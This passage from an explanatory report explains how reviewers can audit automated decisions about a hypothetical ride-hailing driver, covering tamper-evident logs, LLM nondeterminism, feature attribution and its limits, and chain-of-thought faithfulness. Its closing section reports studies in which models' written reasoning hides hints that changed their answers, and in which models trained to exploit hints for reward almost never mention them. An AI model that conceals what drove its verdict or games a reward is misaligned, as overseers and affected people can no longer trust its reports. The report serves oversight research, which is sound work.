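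A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. Changing one digit in the file produces a different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. Each log entry in a hash chain contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If the platform edits an entry from March, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Updating that copy changes the next entry's own fingerprint, which then no longer matches the copy in the entry after it.

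A company that holds the whole chain could edit an entry and then recalculate every fingerprint. The protection therefore comes from regularly giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider. If a regulator or a drivers' union has the fingerprint from 31 March, the company can't rewrite an earlier entry without producing a mismatch.

The same idea can protect a rule that the company wants to keep secret. Kroll and colleagues recommend cryptographic commitments, which they compare to a sealed document in a safe place. On 1 March, the platform uses its weights and threshold to calculate a short string, which it publishes, and an opening key, which it keeps private. If it suspends a driver in May and the driver goes to court, the platform hands over the rule and the key, and the court checks that they match the string. If the threshold was 0.85 from March to May, the platform could not claim in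 September that it had always been 0.80.

The key also keeps the contents hidden. Three whole-number percentages have only about a million combinations, so anyone who saw an ordinary fingerprint of the driver's inputs could try them all and find the one that matched. A commitment prevents this by mixing in the key, which is a long random value.

A commitment shows that the rule existed on 1 March, but not that the platform used it in May. A court or reviewer who may see the rule can check this by running the case again. If the rule has to stay secret, the platform can add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The platform commits separately to the rule, the inputs and the outcome, then proves that the rule gives that outcome for those inputs. It can also prove a property of the rule, for instance that a credit score would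 have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

The article acknowledges that these tools have limits. A company can commit to nonsense or destroy the key. An observer will then know that something is wrong but not what, though a court may presume that the missing contents were unfavourable to the company. The methods can also be inefficient for some applications. If the platform commits to a detour share of 18% that wrongly counts 12 trips, the commitment preserves that error.

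*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) describes a fuller system of this kind, a protocol that lets the public audit secret records against secret rules. It runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant can rewrite, which prevents back-dating. It also makes deletions accountable, which is useful where privacy law requires a company to erase data eventually. Commercial products are simpler. *EU AI Act Article 12*, a vendor's page for a logging product called VCCL, advertises hash chains and digital signatures as a way to comply with the Act. The vendor's claims need independent testing, and even a tamper-evident log can lack a document the reviewer needs.

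### Why a language model may answer differently the second time

A score is calculated by ordinary arithmetic, so a reviewer who runs it again should get the same result. If a language model made the judgement, rerunning it on the same file may produce a different verdict even though nobody has tampered with anything.

Part of the reason is that the program is designed to pick words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. If the operator has stored the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices, a second run can repeat them. The operator can also set the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the most likely fragment. However, *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random choices, and the probabilities behind them can differ between runs.

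Repeated runs of a model on the same input can differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by twenty zeros, then subtracts the large number, returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts the large number from itself before adding 0.1. A server that runs a language model handles several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, so the verdict on a driver can depend on how busy the server was.

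These tiny differences can change which fragment the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and each fragment influences everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 fragments, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the laboratory replaced the relevant calculations with versions whose order doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

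Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that one common software component produced varying answers even when the server handled a single request at a time, so batching is not the only cause. The number format also matters. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports almost perfect repeatability with 32-bit numbers and substantial variation with BF16, a widely used 16-bit format.

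Repeating a request can change a model's verdict, which would matter more to a driver than a change in wording. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to call another program, and changing the batch altered the call in two of them. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four language models judge ten times which of two AI-written answers was better, with the temperature at zero and the version unchanged. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the test. Among the comparisons on which the main model's verdict ever changed, the flip rate was about 40%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that setting the temperature to zero reduced one model's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but another's only from 13.9% to 7.9%.

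These models were grading texts, so the rates for judgements about conduct could be higher or lower. Close cases would probably be the unstable ones again. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, verdicts changed only on items to which the model had assigned an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

Engineers can largely solve the repeatability problem if they control the servers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem, and according to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted batch-independent calculations. *LLM-42* proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it against a repeatable calculation and redoing any part that differs. A platform could use this method for verdicts about people but not for its customer-service chat. The method of Qi and colleagues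 slows generation even less, adding 0.5–0.8% delay over standard batching in their tests. But its guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of hardware, software, number format and batch size, so the audit trail should record these details. An operator that rents the model usually can't control any of them.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that models should not be forced to be deterministic, because the spread of possible answers is itself valuable. This objection has some force for a reviewer, since a repeatable system will return "the driver manipulated fares" every time, even if the opposite verdict was almost as likely. One exact repetition is good evidence that the stored record is genuine, but the reviewer also needs several runs with the randomness switched back on to find out whether the verdict was a close call.

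The number of runs should be fixed in advance, and the trail should include all of them. Kroll and colleagues warn that a decision-maker can run a randomised program repeatedly until it gives the preferred result. A platform could do this to keep a suspension in place, and a sympathetic reviewer could do it to lift one. If seven runs out of ten support the accusation, the model's verdict on this file is unstable. Like the score of 0.83, that proportion is not the probability that the driver cheated.

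### Where the records run out

The most common obstacle may be that the data no longer exist. A platform might store only each driver's current detour share and overwrite it after every trip. Some models also adjust their weights after each decision, so the version that judged the driver is lost within seconds unless somebody saves it. With a rented model, the supplier decides how long a version stays available. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Google's Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A reviewer without access to the original version can still check whether the inputs were accurate, but can't establish whether corrected inputs would have changed the verdict.

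When the model exists but the supplier won't release it, the supplier could run the corrected inputs itself and report the score, but this helps the driver only if everyone trusts the supplier. A commitment and a zero-knowledge proof would reduce the need for trust, but the supplier must have set them up before the dispute. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, discusses how courts could let a small group of people see the code under a duty of confidentiality. Where there are signs of a systemic fault, courts could also require the public authority to explain its system, because the authority holds the information. Sales was discussing government decisions, but the argument applies at least as well to a platform that chose its own supplier and could have negotiated access in the contract.

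A third gap is in the record of the human review. An entry such as "fraud confirmed, agent 4417, 14:02" would probably not have satisfied the Amsterdam court in the Uber case. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs typically cover inputs, outputs, versions and tool calls, but not how people exercised oversight. On human review, even the AI Act's list for biometric systems requires only the identity of whoever verified a result. A useful entry would show which trips the agent opened, what the driver had said about them and why the agent rejected that explanation.

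Agents need to write those reasons at the time, because a reason reconstructed six months later from the same menu of phrases adds no information to the file. Sales notes that English courts are reluctant to let an authority add to or change its reasons later, particularly if no record from the time supports them. He would allow somewhat more leeway for automated systems, since they often can't produce reasons immediately, but he wants judges to be careful where the responsible official can't explain the result.

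If none of these gaps exists, the trail proves that this output came from these inputs under this version of the rule. It doesn't show why the rule weighs the inputs as it does. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about software verification, which can prove that a program matches its specification but not that the specification is lawful or sensible. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than from the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes.

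In the driver's case, the weight on night trips remains unexplained. The training records might show that earlier drivers who worked at night were labelled as fraudulent more often, but not whether those drivers had cheated more or staff had watched them more closely. In the warehouse case, the reviewer could repeat the decision perfectly and get the same accusation, again based on the home address.

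## Finding which facts moved the score

A reviewer who can rerun a decision still has to find out which facts produced it. For the driver's model, this takes a minute with a calculator because every input has a single weight. For larger models, specialists alter the inputs and record how the score changes. Feature attribution uses the results to divide the score among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations use them to find a change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome. The driver's small model is a good test case for both.

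### Shapley values

The best-known form of attribution comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's earnings among its members according to what each of them adds. What a worker adds may depend on who has already joined, so the method averages her contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to software under the name SHAP, with inputs in place of workers and the model's output in place of earnings. The contribution of input *i* is:

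φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The sum runs over every possible S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Suppose an "absent" input takes the average driver's value. In log-odds, the driver's night trips add 0.02 × (50 − 20) = 0.6 regardless of which inputs were added before them. The average over all orders is therefore 0.6, and the Shapley values match the figures in the earlier table: +3.0 for detours, +1.0 for cancellations and +0.6 for night trips.

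The order does matter if the reviewer wants to divide the score itself. Night trips raise the score from 0.05 to 0.08 when they are added first, but from 0.73 to 0.83 when they are added last, because the curve that converts log-odds into a score is steeper there. Averaged over the six possible orders, detours contribute 0.56, cancellations 0.14 and night trips 0.08. These add up to 0.78, the gap between the average driver's 0.05 and this driver's 0.83. Detours account for 65% of the increase in log-odds and 71% of the increase in score. Both figures are correct, so the reviewer should state whether the attribution divides the log-odds or the score.

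Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive division in which the shares add up to the model's output, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share can't fall if the model changes so that the input adds more. But the proof applies only once somebody has decided what the model outputs when an input is missing.

### What it means for an input to be absent

The fraud model can't run without a figure for night trips, so the software that explains it has to substitute a value when it removes the driver's own. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, points out that tables of personal data rarely have a neutral value, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. If the reference were 0% night trips instead of the average 20%, the contribution of this driver's night work would be 1.0 instead of 0.6.

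The software can also fill the blank with values from many real drivers and average the results. It may draw these values from all drivers, or only from those who resemble this driver in the remaining inputs. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using similar drivers, and offer drawing from all drivers as a shortcut that assumes the inputs are independent. The shortcut can produce combinations that hardly any real driver has, such as a night worker's hours with the cancellation record of someone who only does school runs.

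The stricter definition can attribute part of a score to a fact that the model ignores, and this drawback matters more to a reviewer. If night drivers tend to make more detours, learning that someone works at night changes the expected score, even if the model doesn't use night work. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that this version of SHAP can give a large attribution to a completely irrelevant input. A reviewer who wants to know what a decision was based on should therefore usually prefer the shortcut, despite its odd combinations, because it gives no attribution to an input that the model doesn't use.

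The choice of comparison group can even reverse the sign of a contribution. Suppose the platform's night-shift drivers average 9% detours, 10% cancellations and 60% night trips:

| Log-odds | Compared with all drivers | Compared with night-shift drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the group | −3.0 | −0.95 |
| Detours | +3.0 | +2.25 |
| Cancellations | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Night trips | +0.6 | −0.2 |
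| This driver | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Both columns describe the same model correctly. The all-drivers column shows why this driver scores higher than the platform's average, and the night-shift column shows why the driver scores higher than a typical night-shift driver. But an operator who sent the driver only the night-shift figures would imply that night work had lowered the score, although the model raises the score for every additional point of night trips.

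Some choices of comparison group matter less. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between a model's training data and the full dataset as negligible, as long as the two have similar distributions. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) deliberately uses a narrow group, comparing each anomaly with records that closely resemble it. Comparing a flagged driver with similar drivers would help to isolate what is unusual about that person, but it would hide any penalty the model applies to all of them. A reviewer who suspects that the model unfairly penalises night workers therefore needs the comparison with all drivers.

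### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model near a single case with a simple one. The software generates many slightly altered versions of the driver's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the results, giving the most influence to the versions closest to the original record.

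LIME estimates that, for drivers similar to this one, an extra percentage point of detours raises the score by about 0.035, a point of cancellations by 0.014 and a point of night trips by 0.003. By this measure, detours count about twelve times as much as night trips, compared with five times in the Shapley values. The methods differ because LIME estimates the effect of one more point, whereas a Shapley value also reflects how far the driver is from the average. This driver is 12 points from the average for detours and 30 points from it for night trips.

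A reviewer can use the slopes to estimate the effect of a small correction. For example, reclassifying one of the 200 trips would lower the detour share by half a percentage point and the score by just under 0.02. The slopes don't show why the driver scored so much higher than other people. Since LIME favours short explanations, it might also leave out night trips. The result depends partly on which altered records the software happened to generate, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

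### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. These explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or change future ones. They don't require the company to disclose its weights or the person to understand them. The Court of Justice suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

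The platform could give the driver either of these explanations:

- If detours had been 17.1% of trips instead of 18%, the account would have stayed open.
- If night trips had been 39% instead of 50%, the account would have stayed open.

Both are true, and both bring the score just below 0.80. With 200 trips on file, that means two fewer detours or 22 fewer night trips. The first would lead a reviewer to check the route records, and the second to ask why a fraud model counts night work at all.

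The night-work explanation also reveals something that the ranking of contributions hides. The driver's log-odds exceed the threshold by only about 0.21, so any input that contributed more than this was decisive:

| Input | Contribution to log-odds | Score if this input were average | Value low enough to avoid suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detours | +3.0 | 0.20 | 17.1% |
| Cancellations | +1.0 | 0.65 | 12.8% |
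| Night trips | +0.6 | 0.73 | 39% |

Night work contributed least to the score, but without it the score would have been 0.73 and the driver would have kept working. A letter saying that detours had the most influence would be accurate, but it would leave out night work, which the driver might have a much better chance of contesting.

Counterfactual explanations also have limits. Many changes can alter an outcome, and whoever chooses which one to send can draw attention away from the others. Which change counts as smallest also depends on how the software measures distance. Cutting detours by 0.9 points looks like a smaller change than cutting night shifts by 11 points, but a driver may find it easier to swap some night shifts than to avoid detours in a city full of roadworks. The explanation also doesn't guarantee that the driver will be safe next month, because drivers who give up night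 shifts may meet more traffic and make more detours, and the operator may retrain the model.

### Checking an explanation against the model

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it describes what the model did. The most direct check is to change an input and run the model again. In the warehouse case, a reviewer could change only the employee's address, to one near the warehouse, and see whether the accusation disappears. The reviewer could then restore the address and improve her attendance figures. If the score drops only when the address changes, "irregular attendance patterns" is an unfaithful explanation, even if it looks plausible.

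*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a measure that expresses this check as a number between −1 and 1. The software alters the inputs and compares the resulting changes in the prediction with the contributions given in the explanation. Setting the driver's detours, cancellations and night trips to the average, one at a time, lowers the score by 0.63, 0.19 and 0.10. The contributions of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.6 follow these drops closely, so the correlation is close to 1. It would be much lower for an explanation that ranked night trips first.

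Changing one input at a time can miss a reason for the score when two inputs record it. For example, a different fraud model might add 0.6 to a driver's score if there is a passenger complaint, a refunded fare or both, and 0.4 if the account is new. A driver with all three scores 1.0. Deleting only the complaint or only the refund leaves the score at 1.0, because the other still adds 0.6. A reviewer who tried each separately would conclude that neither counted, although together they account for most of the score. Inputs that record the same event need to change together.

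In the same model, two reasonable tests can favour opposite explanations. Suppose one explanation names the complaint as the main reason and another names the new account. A test of *sufficiency* keeps only the named input and measures how much of the score remains. The complaint does better on this test because it preserves 0.6, while the new account preserves only 0.4. A test of *comprehensiveness* removes the named input and measures how far the score falls. The new account does better on this test because removing it lowers the score by 0.4, while removing the complaint leaves the score unchanged. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such reversals among accepted measures and describes them as a practical problem for auditors.

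The replacement values also affect the tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) examines tests that remove inputs in order of their supposed importance and track how quickly the output changes. It argues that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed inputs. A reviewer therefore can't establish faithfulness with a single figure. A better approach is to try realistic replacement values and more than one comparison group, and to rely on the findings that hold across them. In the driver's case, detours make the largest contribution whether he is compared with all drivers or with night-shift drivers, but the direction of the night-work contribution depends on the group.

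### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets.

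One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial program, had rated as high or low risk for reoffending. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the ratings from seven inputs, such as age and number of prior offences. They compared six methods of ranking those inputs. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two rankings ran in broadly opposite directions for multiple defendants. With only seven inputs, the researchers could calculate the Shapley values exactly, so errors in estimating those values can't explain the disagreement.

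The methods disagreed more for a model that classified news articles. Among the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods agreed on both the word and its rank less than 10% of the time. For images, LIME and SHAP largely agreed when they divided a picture into regions, but two methods that scored individual pixels produced rankings with almost no correlation.

In a further study, 25 participants from universities and companies saw conflicting explanations of the COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide for a reviewer looking for a hidden fault. If a time-fraud score was actually based on home address, a reviewer choosing between that explanation and "attendance" would probably find the incorrect one,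 attendance, more convincing.

More recent work suggests that part of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a difference between two methods is informative only if both make the same choices, such as which reference values to use and how to alter the inputs. The most commonly reported comparisons don't meet this condition. In the driver's case, LIME and SHAP gave the night trips different relative weights, and both were correct. Before drawing any conclusion, a reviewer should check that the methods explain the same output, divide the inputs in the same way and treat absent inputs alike.

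The format of an input can affect its rank. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) sorted people's ages in an income dataset into different numbers of bands. With more bands, age became the most important input for a substantially larger share of people. A platform that records night work as "mostly days" or "mostly nights" could therefore get a different ranking from one that records the exact percentage.

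Explanations can also differ when the method stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP repeatedly on the same model and person. An exact Shapley calculation needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of other inputs for each input, which is more than 500 million when there are 30 inputs, so SHAP software usually works from samples. In one example, a model rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors, while the next ranked savings, current account and credit history highest.

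The researchers tested five types of model on four datasets, with 100 comparison cases per run and five runs. They found such changes throughout, including in high-confidence predictions. The sampling generally caused more disagreement than retraining the model did on larger datasets, and less on smaller ones. A technique that summarises the comparison cases made repeated runs more alike, but its explanations could differ sharply from a reference calculated with the full training data. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an explanation is faithful because it is stable.

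When a driver contests a decision, the operator could repeat the calculation many times, use far more comparison cases and report how much each contribution varied. This is probably practical for a single case, since one of the tests by Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours for 9,000 people, or roughly ten seconds each. If the leading factor keeps changing, the operator has no basis for a letter that names a leading factor.

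Krishna and colleagues also cite research showing that people can make explanations misleading, so a reviewer should be able to test an operator's explanation against the model itself.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

Suppose the driver receives a reliable Shapley value of +0.6 for night trips. In the platform's simple model, this means that fewer night trips would have lowered the score, but the same inference doesn't hold for every model.

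Suppose the weight on night work varies. Between 20% and 40%, each additional point adds 0.05 to the log-odds, for a total of 1.0. Between 40% and 50%, each point subtracts 0.04. The total at 50% is again 0.6, so the Shapley value relative to the average driver doesn't change. But a driver who cut night trips from 50% to 45% would now raise the score from 0.83 to 0.86. The Shapley value compares the driver with somebody at 20%, so it doesn't show which way the score moves near 50%.

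Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem affects a large family of methods, those that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output for the comparison group. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own effect. SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

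The proof generalises the night-work example. For any attribution and any behaviour of the model near the case, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Two models can therefore respond in opposite ways to the same small change and still receive the same attribution for that input, so a reviewer who sees only the attribution can't tell them apart. In the worst case, a rule for interpreting attributions does no better than random guessing. If it is guaranteed to detect a particular behaviour at least 70% of the time, it will also raise a false alarm at least 70% of the time for some models without that behaviour.

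This is a worst-case result, and attributions might have been more reliable on real models. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases from each dataset, they varied one input at a time to measure how the model responded, then tried to predict those responses from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output and at identifying the inputs to which the model was sensitive. On tables, simpler methods such as LIME sometimes did much better, though they also failed in many cases.

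Despite the theorem, Shapley values still correctly divide the difference in score between a driver and a comparison group among the inputs. In linear models, they also show how the output responds to a change in an input. But it is a mistake to use them as advice about what the driver should do differently, or as proof that the model ignores an input whose contribution is zero.

The researchers' remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model many times. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether small changes in any of ten inputs affect the output, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real effects detected. This assumes a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change. For an ordinary fraud score, 20,000 runs may take only seconds, but for a language model billed by the word, they could cost more than the dispute is worth. The number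 of runs needed also grows exponentially when testing combinations of inputs.

### Equally accurate models with different grounds

The platform's model has a weight of 0.10 on cancellations and 0.02 on night trips. Suppose a second model has the same starting value and the same weight on detours, but a weight of 0.16 on cancellations and 0 on night trips. It gives this driver −3.0 + 3.0 + 1.6 = 1.6, which is the same score of 0.83. Under this model, night trips added nothing to the score, so changing the number of them would not have saved the account.

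Past data may not show which model is better. If every extra point of cancellations among earlier drivers came with three extra points of night trips, the two models would have given each of those drivers identical scores. A random number at the start of training or a developer's preference for a certain type of model could then determine which one the platform ended up with. Researchers call the existence of many comparably accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

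The two models can give different scores to a driver who doesn't fit the old pattern. Somebody with 18% detours, an average number of cancellations and 90% night trips would score 0.80 under the platform's model and lose access to the account, but would score 0.50 under the other model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes the same problem in lending and criminal justice, and quotes Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), who called it a "crisis of justifiability". A company can hardly claim that the evidence required a suspension if the driver would have kept the account under an equally accurate model.

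Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, studied models that reach the same decision but attribute it to different inputs. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons between models with matching predictions, across 24 datasets, the correlation between the two models' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models based on decision trees often differed from linear ones. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant as high risk, but one attributes 38% of the result to prior convictions and the other attributes 42% to age.

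This preprint has a single author. It treats predictions as matching if they give the same yes-or-no answer, so the underlying scores may differ. Its measure also counts changes in the order of minor inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that differing attributions are evidence, but not proof, that two models work differently inside.

Correlated inputs are especially hard to rank by influence. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no ranking of such inputs can at once describe each model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more models and reporting a tie when the data can't separate two inputs. They are independent researchers and others need to confirm their figures,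 but the two fraud models show how the problem arises.

Averaging helps a developer who wants to know which inputs generally predict fraud. It is less suitable for a driver who wants to know why an account was closed, because only one model made that decision. If that model used night work, then night work was a ground for the decision, even if 24 other models would have ignored it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that even a faithful explanation produced after the fact can be arbitrary. The explanation may accurately describe grounds that the model has only by chance.

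*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a measure of how consistently models reach the same prediction when developers train them in the same way on different samples of equal size. If the platform trained 20 such models and only 11 of them flagged the driver for suspension, a reviewer could see that the decision depended heavily on chance. Developers can also search the set of accurate models for a less discriminatory one. If they found one that was just as accurate without using night trips, the platform could no longer argue that it needed this input to catch fraud.

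### Influence and relevance

A faithful attribution shows that night trips added 0.6 to the driver's log-odds, but it can't show that night work should count. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a model that uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. An attribution or a rerun may reveal that the watermark influenced the prediction, but a reviewer needs some knowledge of medicine and hospitals to recognise that a watermark has no bearing on whether the patient is ill.

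The distinction also applies to inputs that clearly belong in the model. Detours are relevant to fare fraud, and the attribution correctly shows that they contributed +3.0. But the detour figure the model used was inaccurate, because 12 of the driver's 36 detours went around a closed bridge, and those trips account for half of the contribution. The attribution also leaves out facts the model never received, such as a passenger's request for a different route, even if they would settle the case.

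*Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a legal analysis, concludes that people need explanation methods to contest automated decisions, but that they also need genuine human oversight and a right to challenge the result. To check the addition for night work, somebody therefore has to look for evidence outside the model. The platform could investigate random samples of day and night trips equally thoroughly and compare how much fraud it finds. If the rates are the same, it has no good reason to add 0.6 for night work, and without that addition the driver's score is below the threshold. If night trips do involve more fraud, the platform still has to justify suspending someone partly because of what other people working the same hours have done.

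## Checking the written reasons of a language model

Suppose the platform gives the driver's whole file to a language model instead of using a scoring formula. The model writes that the driver took needlessly long routes on 36 of 200 trips, mostly at night, that two passengers complained about the fare, and that nothing in the file supports the driver's story about a closed bridge. It concludes that the driver manipulated fares.

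A reviewer would probably find this much easier to use than a score of 0.83. It reads like a fraud investigator's note, with evidence, a reply to the driver's objection and a conclusion. When a colleague writes such a note, the reviewer can usually assume that she looked at the trips before deciding, and would have decided differently if the trips had been different. The reviewer can't safely assume either of these things about a language model, even if its text looks sensible.

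### Reasons written before and after the verdict

If the operator instructs the model to give its verdict before its reasons, the written reasons can't have influenced the verdict. The model writes whatever plausibly follows the file and the verdict, and it might have defended the opposite verdict just as fluently if it had written that first. The explanation may still name the real grounds for the verdict, but the reviewer has no particular reason to expect it to.

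A chain of thought, often shortened to CoT, is the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long ones, usually followed by a shorter answer for the user that includes its own reasons. A chain of thought can influence the verdict, because the model computes the verdict from the file and the reasoning together. But the driver's name in the file could also affect the verdict directly, or change which facts the model emphasises, without appearing in the reasoning. The model may also favour one verdict so strongly from the start that the reasoning only justifies it.

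An operator with enough control over the model can alter its written reasoning to test whether that reasoning affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal between tasks. A reviewer could insert "the city's records confirm that the bridge was closed" into the model's reasoning about the driver and let the model finish from there. If the accusation never changes, the passage about the bridge probably had little effect on it. A change would show that the text contributed to the verdict, though *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that such a test doesn't prove the model relied on the text alone.

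Even researchers often skip this step. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model.

### The hint experiments

Under the Dutch authority's draft guidance, a model's own account of its verdict does not count as an explanation. Researchers have tried to measure how often such accounts leave out something that influenced the answer, mostly by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Young reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this with cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers, or a suggestion attributed to an authority. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought.

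Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the hint was followed by a switch to that answer, they treated it as the cause and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced it. Training that rewarded correct answers improved disclosure modestly before the gains levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for a reward, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

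Young repeated the design with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A sixth type of hint, which only reordered the options, seldom changed an answer, and Young left it out of the main comparison.

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
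| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates have counterparts in a driver's file. A note that the system flagged the account last year resembles the model's earlier answer, and a manager's remark that this driver is definitely cheating resembles the professor's opinion. Either might make a guilty verdict more likely while the written reasons discuss only detours. The experiments don't show how often this happens with real files, but a reviewer could remove such notes and run the model again.

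The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases, with models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the rate reported by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime and that the two studies judged acknowledgement differently. The last explanation is plausible because a second way of grading the same texts raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The stricter grader checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the second method accepted any passage with a phrase such as "the professor believes". A supplier that claims its model discloses 90% of influences should therefore have to say what counts as disclosure.

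The test has other weaknesses. With only a few options, a model can guess the hinted answer, and the researchers then wrongly count the hint as the cause. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this objection to a similar test by the AI company Anthropic in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It also pointed out that the hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down.

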